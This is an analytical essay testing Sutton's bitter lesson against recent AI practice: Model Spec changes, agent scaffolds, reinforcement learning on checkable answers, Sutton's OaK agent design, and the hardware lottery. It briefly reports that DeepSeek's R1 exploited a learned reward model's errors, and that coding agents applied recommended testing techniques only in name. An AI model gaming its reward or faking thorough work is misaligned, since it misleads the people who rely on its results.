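OpenAI publishes its written principles in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The update also removes much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

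A style rule is usually a guess about what helps the reader. A company might tell its model to keep answers under three paragraphs. That limit suits someone who wants to know when a shop closes, but not someone who wants help with a contract. A model that can tell the difference does better without the rule. Dropping such rules fits the bitter lesson well, because the company still sets the goal of being useful to the reader but leaves the method to the model.

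It can be hard to separate a goal from advice on how to reach it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the retired "style" included whole sections called "love humanity" and "be curious". He says that loving humanity isn't a style, and he would have given these sections more prominence. If he is right, OpenAI removed part of the goal along with the advice.

Mowshowitz also finds the new document much like the old one. The strictest prohibitions and the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users are the same. The new document still consists mainly of rules about how a model should act, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character. OpenAI also added several pages on how a model should use what it knows about a user. The move from rules to judgment therefore applies only to parts of the document.

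Some rules are worth keeping however capable models become. For example, the new Spec discusses a user who may come to regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The rule would still apply to a model that predicted regret more accurately, because it concerns who gets to decide.

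### Do scaffolds help stronger models less?

The last hand-made layer is the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and fixed workflow that people write around a model to make it act as an agent. Scaffolds are quick to write and discard, so they are a good place to see built-in knowledge become less useful.

Prompts are the handmade part whose effect has been measured most clearly. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke et al., 2025) tested similar instructions on hard science questions. The instructions raised the average scores of two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by more than 10 points. The gain was about 3 points for o3-mini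 and o4-mini, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by about 3 points.

Tools for programming agents have followed a similar course. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues at Princeton built SWE-agent, a scaffold that gave GPT-4 Turbo a specially designed file viewer and editor. The model used ordinary tools poorly, and fixed 18 percent of a set of real software bugs with the special ones, against 11 percent with an ordinary command line. A year later the same group released mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of code that gave the model only a command line. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4, it fixed about 65 percent of the bugs in a related test.

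*The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* (Zmiev, 2026) extends this into a general rule that the next model makes every workflow useless. Stanislav Zmiev, a software developer, reports that mini-SWE-agent matched or beat two much more elaborate agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on the DeepSWE benchmark. He also lists workflows that he thinks particular models made unnecessary. For example, programmers used to have an agent write a detailed plan first so that it wouldn't lose track of a long list of tasks, until GPT-5.4 could keep track without one. He observes that such workflows often stay popular for months after they stop helping, which resembles Sutton's complaint about researchers. His list is based on his own experience, not on measurements.

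One of his main pieces of evidence is Dan Luu's *agentic testing* (2026), which does contain measurements. Luu, a programmer, asked agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program for Zstd, a file compression method. He wrote 26 versions of the request. One had no extra instructions, and the other 25 each added a different one, such as to use a particular testing tool or to write the tests before the program. Another four versions gave the agent a "skill", a longer file of advice. Luu ran every version 80 times at each of two levels of effort and counted the programs that passed every hidden test.

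The request with no extra instructions did well above average. Writing tests first did badly, and so did the popular skills, one of which came from a collection with 250,000 stars on GitHub. Nothing did dramatically better than the rest, and Luu warns against reading much into the exact order.

The advice failed because the agents mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway, or used the recommended technique in name only. Differential testing, for instance, means writing a program in two independent ways and looking for differences in their results. In 135 of 160 runs the agents did something that resembled this, but none wrote two full versions, and where the method might have caught a bug, they put the same bug into both copies. Agents with Verus, a tool for proving that code is correct, proved things that were never in doubt. For example, one proof assumed that three numbers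 were within a certain range and concluded that two of them were.

This supports Zmiev's rule less than it first appears to. Luu tested only one model, so the results can't show that instructions help stronger models less. Luu also considers agents bad at testing in general, so the instructions weren't disrupting good habits. Naming a technique conveys very little of what an expert knows about using it. Luu's own skill, which did acceptably, aimed to steer agents away from their usual mistakes, while the others read like tutorials. Detailed knowledge of what a model does wrong may still be worth writing down, although it will go out of date when the next model makes different mistakes.

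Scaffolds can also help by adding computation. In late 2025 the start-up Poetiq put Google's Gemini 3 Pro into a loop that proposed a solution to a visual puzzle, tested it on the puzzle's worked examples and tried again. The score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of such puzzles, rose from 31 to 54 percent, while the cost rose from $0.81 to about $31 per puzzle. People wrote the loop, but it mostly added search and contained little knowledge about any particular puzzle. Sutton would have less reason to expect this kind of scaffold to become useless, though a developer could train a model to run the same loop by itself.

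Zmiev allows for exceptions too. Many of the old workflows still help small models that people run on their own computers, which fits the idea that a scaffold makes up for what a model can't yet do. With the strongest models, he still recommends a skill that asks users what they want before the work starts. Their answers are goals, which a model can't learn in advance from any amount of text.

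## Can reinforcement learning free language models from human knowledge?

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict what people write, including their mistakes. For some questions, a program can check an answer without relying on how a person would have found it. Developers now use such checks in reinforcement learning, so a language model can learn from its own successful attempts as well as from human text.

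### Learning from answers that a program can check

The method needs a language model and a set of questions whose answers a program can check. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, with its reasoning. The answers differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests if the answer is computer code. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
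3. The training procedure calculates how each answer did compared with the rest of its group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. For step 3, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used the formula

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is an answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it scores 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. But if all 16 are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on a model that already gets some answers right.

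### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Developers usually begin by training a model on examples of good reasoning that people have written or corrected. Guo and colleagues skipped that stage because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. They noted that people's written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that went into them. They gave the model a short instruction to write its reasoning before its answer, and they weighted the reward for following this format equally with the reward for correct answers.

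Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When it answered each question several times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7 percent. Its reasoning became much longer, and it wrote "wait" more often before going back over a step.

A lot of human input remained. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues write that this text included a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had seen many examples of reasoning and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. People had also written most of the questions, including about 26,000 mathematics problems with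 known answers. DeepSeek left out proofs because a program couldn't easily check them.

Despite its name, R1-Zero therefore resembles AlphaGo, which began with human games, more than it resembles AlphaGo Zero.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek put some human examples back when it trained the finished model, R1. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model produced thousands more examples like these. R1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, scoring 83.3 percent on one test against 46.6. But it did worse on a Chinese mathematics competition (78.8 against 88.1) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.8). The two models' training differed in several other ways, so the rewritten examples may not have caused these lower scores. In a separate test, rewarding the model for keeping to one language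 slightly lowered its performance. DeepSeek accepted this because people want readable answers, which is a goal rather than a belief about how to solve problems.

### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also removed the human-written questions. Their model invents programming tasks and then tries to solve them. Suppose a program doubles a number and adds 3, so an input of 5 gives 13. The model might have to predict the 13, find an input that produces 13, or write the program from examples such as 5 → 13 and 6 → 15. The system checks the model's answers by running the code in Python, so nobody has to supply the right ones.

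The model earns one reward for solving tasks and another for inventing useful ones. The second reward is 1 minus the model's success rate on the task, except that a task it always or never solves earns nothing. If it solves a task in two of eight attempts, the reward for inventing that task is 0.75. This encourages the model to invent tasks that are difficult but possible, and the tasks get harder as it improves.

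The process started from a single example, a program that returns whatever it receives. Zhao and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter coding version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 48.6. The mathematics score alone rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the invented tasks were about programs. Larger models gained more, about 6 points at 3 billion parameters and 13 at 14 billion, which is a good sign on the scaling test. However, the method raised the average score of Meta's Llama 3.1 by 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points gained by training on human-made problems.

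The "zero" in the title refers only to data added after pre-training. Qwen's pre-training had already included an enormous amount of code that people wrote. Zhao and colleagues also chose the three kinds of task, wrote the prompts, and required every program to give the same result each time it runs. These choices contain little knowledge of how to solve any particular problem, so most of the human knowledge in the system came from pre-training.

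### Does the training add abilities?

Andrew Zhao and Yang Yue, who worked on *Absolute Zero*, also contributed to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which questions how much this kind of training achieves. The paper compares models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. If a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

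An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable, but it can no longer solve problem B, which the base model would probably have solved within 256 attempts.

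Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved, at least one of its solutions was valid.

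Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, did expand the range of problems it could solve. If the conclusion about reinforcement learning held in general, the human text used to train the base model would limit what the model could do after reinforcement learning. But they acknowledged that more training, or tasks in which a model interacts with its surroundings over many steps, might change the result.

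ProRL, also from 2025, argued that longer and more carefully controlled training does extend what a model can solve. Experiments from 2026 suggest that both sides are partly right.

For short training runs, there is more evidence for Yue and colleagues' view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Longer training modestly improved reasoning in some cases. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers a model gave, but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

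But an unchanged total can hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. A fair number that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly cancelled out the gains. When the researchers updated the model only on the hardest problems, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method that protects problems the base model can solve only occasionally. Most of the benefit came from keeping these problems solvable, and the method didn't help with problems the model couldn't solve at all.

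Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to problems that a model always fails, because every answer scores 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they gave the model up to 256 attempts at each problem, picked 20 problems near the limits of what it could solve, and trained it on another model's worked solutions to these before continuing with reinforcement learning. Afterward, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points lower. The gain required outside knowledge, but only about 60 worked solutions.

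Results from longer tasks are more favourable to reinforcement learning. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that learned to search for information over many steps. After three rounds of training, it did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. But Yue and colleagues' tests allowed hundreds of attempts, so the base model might have caught up if it had been given more.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of solving a problem falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 70 percent of the time, it will succeed about once in 1.6 million attempts. If training raises its reliability on each step to 95 percent, it will succeed about once in eight attempts. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem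 that was out of reach in practice. It can then learn from its successes to work on still longer problems.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce any solution, so the claim that a base model could already solve a problem is meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts. There is also a theoretical reason to be cautious about starting from a weak model. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, improving much on the base model may take exponentially many checks of whether an answer is right.

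### Mathematics that nobody had written down

Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs, and the leading companies' models have gone much further. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with n. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes a separate refutation, in which an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

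No human text contained these algorithms, and researchers assumed in much of the literature that they couldn't exist. A system that could only repeat or recombine what people believed would have been unlikely to find them. But a proof doesn't show how much of the system's ability came from reinforcement learning, human mathematics in the training text, or a long search while it worked on the problem.

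Sutton thinks mathematics is a special case. He told Patel in 2025 that people have to learn from experience how the physical world responds to their actions, but that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is "more like standard planning". In the conversation with Sequoia Capital, he compared mathematics to Go. The rules of Go determine the position after each move, and Lean determines the state of a proof after each step, so a program can plan in either without having to learn how its world works.

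He is right that reliable checking makes mathematics unusually suitable. DeepSeek had no such check for tasks like writing, so it relied on human examples and a learned reward model. It used the reward model for only the last 400 steps of R1's training because R1 began to exploit the reward model's errors. Rubrics can extend the method to such tasks, but they often reintroduce expert knowledge. But a problem can be hard even when its rules are known. People knew the rules of logic long before anyone found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, and a blind search through all possible proofs would never have found it. A model also has to learn which steps are promising, and Lean can't identify them in advance.

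Sutton went further and said the field had no examples of a program that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he allowed there might be a counterexample. MuZero is one, since it learned a model that substituted for the rules of chess and used it to search. A narrower claim by his colleague Khurram Javed fits the evidence better. Javed said existing systems predict the next moment or move, and don't plan with larger abstractions they discovered themselves, such as "fly to Edmonton".

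### Is human text a good place to start?

In the 2025 interview, Patel suggested that human text gives a model a reasonable first guess at how to approach problems, so that it gets some answers right and can learn from those successes. Sutton disagreed because he thinks a first guess has to be about some ground truth, and pre-training has none. He called training without a goal "starting in the wrong place".

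In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) replied with an analogy from Ilya Sutskever that compares human text to fossil fuel. The supply is limited, but industry couldn't have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without coal and oil. Patel also pointed out that AlphaGo started from human games and still played better than any human. He expects a later system to learn everything from scratch and do better still, as AlphaZero did, but he doesn't think this makes it a mistake to train earlier systems on human text.

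Patel also denies that imitation and reinforcement learning are as different as Sutton says. He describes pre-training as reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model guesses one token and is rewarded for how well it predicted. Sutton would answer that the reward is for guessing what a person wrote, not for being right. Patel accepts this but says the important question is whether imitation helps a model learn from real tests later. He thinks it clearly does, because models that began with human text have since solved unseen olympiad problems and built working software.

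For current methods, Patel has the better argument. Two players who choose random moves in Go still produce a winner, so AlphaZero could learn something from its first games. But if a language model started with random weights and chose each token at random from a list of 128,000, it would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 3 × 10²⁵ attempts. All its rewards would be 0, so it would learn nothing.

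The rewards also contain very little information. Patel notes that a model learns roughly one bit, right or wrong, from an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. On that estimate, R1-Zero received less than a megabyte of information from the rewards for its 5.3 million answers. This was enough to change how the model used the mathematics it already knew, but far too little to teach it mathematics from nothing.

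Sutton could reply that this is a weakness of the training method and doesn't show that models need human text. He told Patel that an agent should learn from everything it senses, and that the reward is only a small part of that. An infant who drops a cup learns what happens to dropped cups even if nobody praises or scolds it. Patel agrees that language models lack an efficient way to learn like this. Researchers had told him that the simplest approach, further training on everything a model observes, doesn't work very well.

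Sutton also argues from history that researchers who begin with human knowledge struggle to abandon it. DeepMind is a counterexample, since the team that trained AlphaGo on human games trained AlphaGo Zero without them the following year. An AI company would give up much more by abandoning human text. Javed told Sequoia Capital that a new kind of learner would almost certainly perform worse at first, and that the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that. Javed's explanation is more specific than Sutton's, but it depends on the new approach eventually doing better, which nobody has shown.

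The two sides agree more than the interview suggested. Javed said that developers can do as much pre-training as they want, and that he mainly objects to the models not learning afterwards. Patel also considers this a serious gap. They disagree about whether developers can fix it in existing models. Patel suggests that a model could learn to call a training program as a tool and so teach itself whatever doesn't fit in its prompt, though he is unsure how well this would work. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch, because his algorithms learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge. Patel expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

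### Who makes the practice world?

A model that learns from its own attempts still needs somebody to provide tasks to practise on. Patel, summarising Sutton's side, describes today's training environments as playgrounds that people furnish to teach particular skills. For its programming problems, for example, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate tests, then checked the tests against solutions that people had submitted to programming competitions. It kept only the tests that accepted correct solutions and rejected wrong ones, so the choice of synthetic tests depended on people's past work.

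*Absolute Zero* needs less of this help. The model generates the tasks and Python checks them, which answers Javed's question about who would produce synthetic data if the engineers were on holiday. Sutton's objection that a small program can only create a small world is also weaker here, because Python can run any program the model writes, and the supply of tasks is practically unlimited.

Outside programming and mathematics, his objection is stronger. A robot's motors wear out in ways a simulator's designers may not have included, and Sutton said he could not learn from any synthetic data what the person opposite him was thinking. But neither he nor Javed rejects simulation entirely. Javed wants agents to learn from simulators they make themselves. If an agent builds its own model of how its motors behave, it can correct the model whenever a prediction fails, whereas an engineer's simulator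 improves only when an engineer notices the error.

### The era of experience

Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, set out their alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their actions, over months or years rather than within single conversations. Their rewards would come from measurable results, not from a person's opinion of an answer. If someone asked such an agent to improve their fitness, for example, it could learn from their heart rate, sleep and daily steps. People would still choose the goal, but the agent could discover methods that no expert would have recommended.

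AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that Silver and Sutton cite as an example, fits Patel's argument well because it started from human knowledge. It trained on about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, then produced a hundred million more by trial and error. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

Sutton's theoretical argument for this approach is that the world is too big for anyone to prepare for in advance. He and Javed call this the big world hypothesis. Javed points out that two of the largest AI systems could never fully model each other, because they would be equally complex. Every agent must therefore use approximations, and the best ones depend on which part of the world the agent is in. Sutton told Patel that people become useful in a job by learning what their particular clients and colleagues want, which no training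 on average people could teach them.

This is a strong argument for continuing to learn, but it doesn't show that an agent should start without human text. A new employee has to learn about the company but already knows how to read. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how much an agent gains by changing its weights instead of keeping notes. Javed answers that a network can only use notes by drawing on what it has already learned. He compares this to people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, which requires changing skills they had relied on all their lives.

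### From OaK to Oak Lab

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for an agent that would learn like this. An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as "go to the charger until you are connected". The agent would build its abstractions in a cycle:

1. It invents features that describe its situation and keeps the useful ones.
2. It sets itself the task of bringing about an important feature.
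3. It learns an option that does this.
4. It learns what usually happens when it follows the option, such as how long it takes and where it ends up.
5. It plans with these larger actions as well as with single movements, and uses what it learns to look for better features.

A cleaning robot might notice that "battery is charging" matters, learn to reach the charger, and then plan its day with the two-minute trip there as a single step, rather than planning each turn of its wheels. People would design this cycle, but the robot would supply its contents, including the knowledge that chargers are important.

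The cycle depends on a network that can keep learning for a long time, and ordinary deep learning is bad at this. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell apart two kinds of ImageNet pictures. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 percent early on to 77 percent by about the 2,000th task, no better than that of a single-layer network. Continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing a few little-used units with new random ones, avoided the decline. It also helped a simulated four-legged robot keep learning to walk as the floor's friction changed.

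These experiments measured how well a network did on each new task, so they show that it can keep learning but not that it remembers what it learned before. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes combining continual backpropagation with a separate, learned step size for each weight. A few weights would then change quickly with each new example, while most would barely change, so old knowledge would survive. He told Sequoia Capital that he hopes to put these parts together "in the next couple years". The networks in the published experiments were tiny compared with a language model, so nobody knows whether the method would work at that size.

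In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, video-game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton as calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of a thorough reworking. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026), Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying past data, but the company is in its earliest stages.

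Oak Lab's research follows the Alberta Plan, a list of twelve steps that Sutton published with colleagues in 2022. Sutton considers step two, continual deep learning, almost the most important because the rest depends on it. The later steps, in which an agent discovers its own abstractions and plans with them, are still only planned. Language models trained on checkable rewards have already produced new mathematics, but only after first being trained on human writing.

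## Can the bitter lesson be tested, or is it a slogan?

When language models produce new mathematics, a supporter of the bitter lesson can credit search and learning, while a doubter can credit the human mathematics in the training text. Both explanations fit the facts, which is a problem for the lesson because a claim that fits any outcome makes no predictions.

Other apparent counterexamples can also be read as support for the lesson. Breunig, in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, offers Stockfish, which beat Leela with a far smaller network and a search that people had designed for chess. But a defender could reply that Stockfish still wins by search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends. Metavert's *Scaling Hypothesis vs The Bitter Lesson* treats DeepSeek's cheap but strong models of early 2025 as a challenge to the idea that bigger is better, yet "entirely consistent with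 the Bitter Lesson". If expensive and cheap systems both confirm the lesson when they win, it is hard to think of a winning system that would count against it.

Metavert calls the lesson "closer to a design philosophy", and a design philosophy can give good advice without being testable. But Sutton also describes what has happened and predicts that it will keep happening, and it should be possible to test those claims.

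### A version that could fail

To test the lesson, researchers have to name a built-in assumption before seeing the results, then compare two methods that are as similar as possible except that only one has the assumption. The lesson predicts that the assumption's advantage will shrink as computation grows. If the advantage stays the same or increases, the prediction has failed.

Convolution assumes that neighbouring pixels help to predict one another. Walton (2025) points out in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* that this assumption fails for QR codes. A tester could therefore predict that a convolutional network's early lead on photographs will shrink as computation increases, and that it will have little or no lead on QR codes. The second prediction tests whether the lead comes from the assumption.

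Brehmer and colleagues' experiment with colliding objects is nearly such a test. At 10¹⁸ operations, the network without built-in symmetry needs 12 times as much computation as the network with it. If their fitted curves continue, that factor will fall to about 5 at 10²¹ operations and 2 at 10²⁴. If the true curves are parallel, it will stay near 12. A run a hundred times larger than their largest could probably show which is true. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results on molecules suggest that the factor might even grow.

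One failed prediction wouldn't refute the lesson, because Sutton describes a general tendency and because rotational symmetry is exactly true, unlike most of the knowledge people build in. A fair test needs many cases. Researchers could list twenty hand-made components in use today, including tokenizers, mel bands and Stockfish's search rules, and measure how much each one helps. They would then repeat the measurements in ten years, when the same money should buy about a hundred times as much computation at Sutton's historical rate. If most of the components still helped as much as before, that would be strong evidence against the lesson. Setting a date would also address Nielsen's complaint that "ultimately" could mean any length of time.

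Sutton's critics have made some predictions of this kind. Marcus expected DeepMind's game programs to do worse without their remaining built-in knowledge, but MuZero then did just as well without the rules in its search. Brooks expected networks without convolution to need many orders of magnitude more computation, but the Vision Transformer didn't. These results are better evidence for Sutton than his own examples, because his critics named the assumptions in advance.

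### Scoring twenty years of vision papers

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to measure the lesson's influence on a whole field. They took a random sample of about 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, for 2005 to 2024. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) read each paper's title and abstract and scored it from 0 to 10 on five questions:

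1. Does it prefer learning from data to human engineering?
2. Does it prefer search and optimisation to hand-made rules of thumb?
3. Does the method improve with more computation?
4. Is the method general, or specific to one problem?
5. Does it rest on mathematical principles, or imitate human thinking and biology?

The average scores for learning and for improving with computation rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, but the average score for search did not.

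Yousefi and Collins also compared each paper's total score with its citation count. For papers from 2015, each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 15 percent more citations, so a paper ten points ahead of another would have about four times as many. The relationship was strongest that year, but the total score still explained only 17 percent of the variation in citations, and it explained almost none in 2011 and 2021.

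The separate scores support Sutton less than the total does. Papers that scored higher for improving with computation had more citations in all twenty years, though the link was often too weak to rule out chance. Generality, the quality most at issue in the bitter lesson, had no consistent relationship with citations. From 2016 to 2021, papers with higher scores for search had fewer citations than otherwise similar papers, although search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends.

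Yousefi and Collins warn against relying on these separate results because the five scores tend to rise and fall together. The results are unstable. An extra point for learning was associated with 86 percent more citations for papers from 2022, but 46 percent fewer for papers from 2024. The citation counts date from July 2024, about a month after that year's conference, so the newest papers had little time to collect any.

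Using language models as judges causes further problems. The prompt described the bitter lesson's claims, and the training data probably included discussion of the most famous papers, so the models may have recognised which ones became successful. No human experts checked the scores. The three models mostly agreed, except on the fifth question, but they were trained on much of the same text and could make the same mistakes.

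A sample rating in the study's appendix shows how easily a judge can make a successful paper fit the lesson. It gives the paper that introduced the Transformer 8 out of 10 for search, on the grounds that attention "can be considered a form of search over heuristics". Attention sets how much each word draws on the others. It doesn't try different solutions and keep the best, so by Sutton's standards the paper should have scored well for learning and poorly for search.

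Citations also measure popularity, while Sutton's claim is about which methods work best in the long run. Researchers who moved to deep learning after 2012 cited other deep learning papers, and they would have done so even if deep learning had been a passing fashion. The study is reasonable evidence that vision researchers came to favour learning and scale, but it can't show that they were right to do so.

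### Choosing the cases

Sutton chose his four fields after their outcomes were clear. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus objected that these fields are "closed-ended", whereas common sense is open-ended. Winning at Go is different from making sense of a news story, or from improvising an air filter on a damaged spacecraft, as the Apollo 13 team had to. Breunig adds that success in Sutton's fields is easy to measure. Anyone can check whether a program won a chess game, or compare a transcript with the words spoken. In his experience, most companies struggle even to define their goals. This seriously limits Sutton's evidence, because search and learning both need some measure of success to improve on.

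Marcus illustrated his objection with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. When he gave it a prompt in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it generated seventeen as the new total. When he wrote that he had left his clothes at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, it generated "at my mom's house". He predicted that systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right but never becoming reliable.

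Current language models answer questions like these easily, mostly because of larger networks, more text and reinforcement learning, without hand-written rules about frogs or laundry. Language is a fairer test of Sutton's claim than his original four fields because the outcome was unknown when he wrote. The results largely support him, apart from the loophole about human-written text. Marcus could reply that language models have internal models of the world after all, but they would have learned these in training rather than had them built in by researchers.

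His worry about reliability has held up better. An essay on Econlib, an economics website, describes a 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans in which larger scale raises the average quality of an AI system's answers but leaves surprising failures, which users tend to meet just where they most need help. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

Sutton's list also leaves out general methods that failed. With its Universe project in 2016, OpenAI tried to use rewards to train agents to operate websites and games with a keyboard and mouse. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on it, told Patel that it came far too early, since random key presses almost never earn a reward. Agents now use computers well, but they start from language models, so they don't have to learn from rewards what a button is for. Mowshowitz takes the episode as a sign that waiting may be better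 when something is extremely hard.

Sutton can say that the failed methods were general but came too early. He should then allow the same excuse for a hand-built system that fails today. To find out which approach works more often, someone would have to count the successes and failures of both, and the result would depend on when they counted. In 1977, Goldstein and Papert looked at two decades of disappointing general methods and drew the opposite lesson from Sutton's.

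Nielsen points to successes that Sutton leaves out because people don't call them AI. Operating systems and pocket calculators run on explicit instructions, not trained networks. Programmers now use language models to write many such instructions, but the result is still ordinary code. In factoring large whole numbers, Nielsen writes, better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than faster computers. He thinks it is "defining the problem away" to count only problems that resist explicit programming. That objection is stronger against applying the lesson to software in general than against a claim about AI research alone.

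### The hardware lottery

Even a complete count of successes and failures would be a flawed test of the bitter lesson, because a method's success depends partly on the computers available at the time. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example of an idea that lost for decades is neural networks. Researchers had invented backpropagation by the 1960s and combined it with convolutional networks by 1989, but few accepted deep networks as promising until the 2010s.

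The processors of the time were part of the reason. An ordinary processor handles complicated instructions well, but it mostly works through them in sequence and must keep fetching data from memory. A neural network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications that can be done at the same time. Graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games and animation, happened to be good at this. In Hooker's example, a Google system in 2012 used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, and a year later another system did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

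Sutton treats computation as one resource whose price keeps falling. According to Hooker, the price fell much faster for some kinds of calculation than for others. A method may therefore look scalable because it consists of operations that current chips do cheaply.

Luck with the available hardware and software may partly explain why hand-written rules dominated early AI and why learning later replaced them. Until the mid-1990s, many AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, programming languages well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Most of the specialised AI machines of the 1980s were also better suited to logic.

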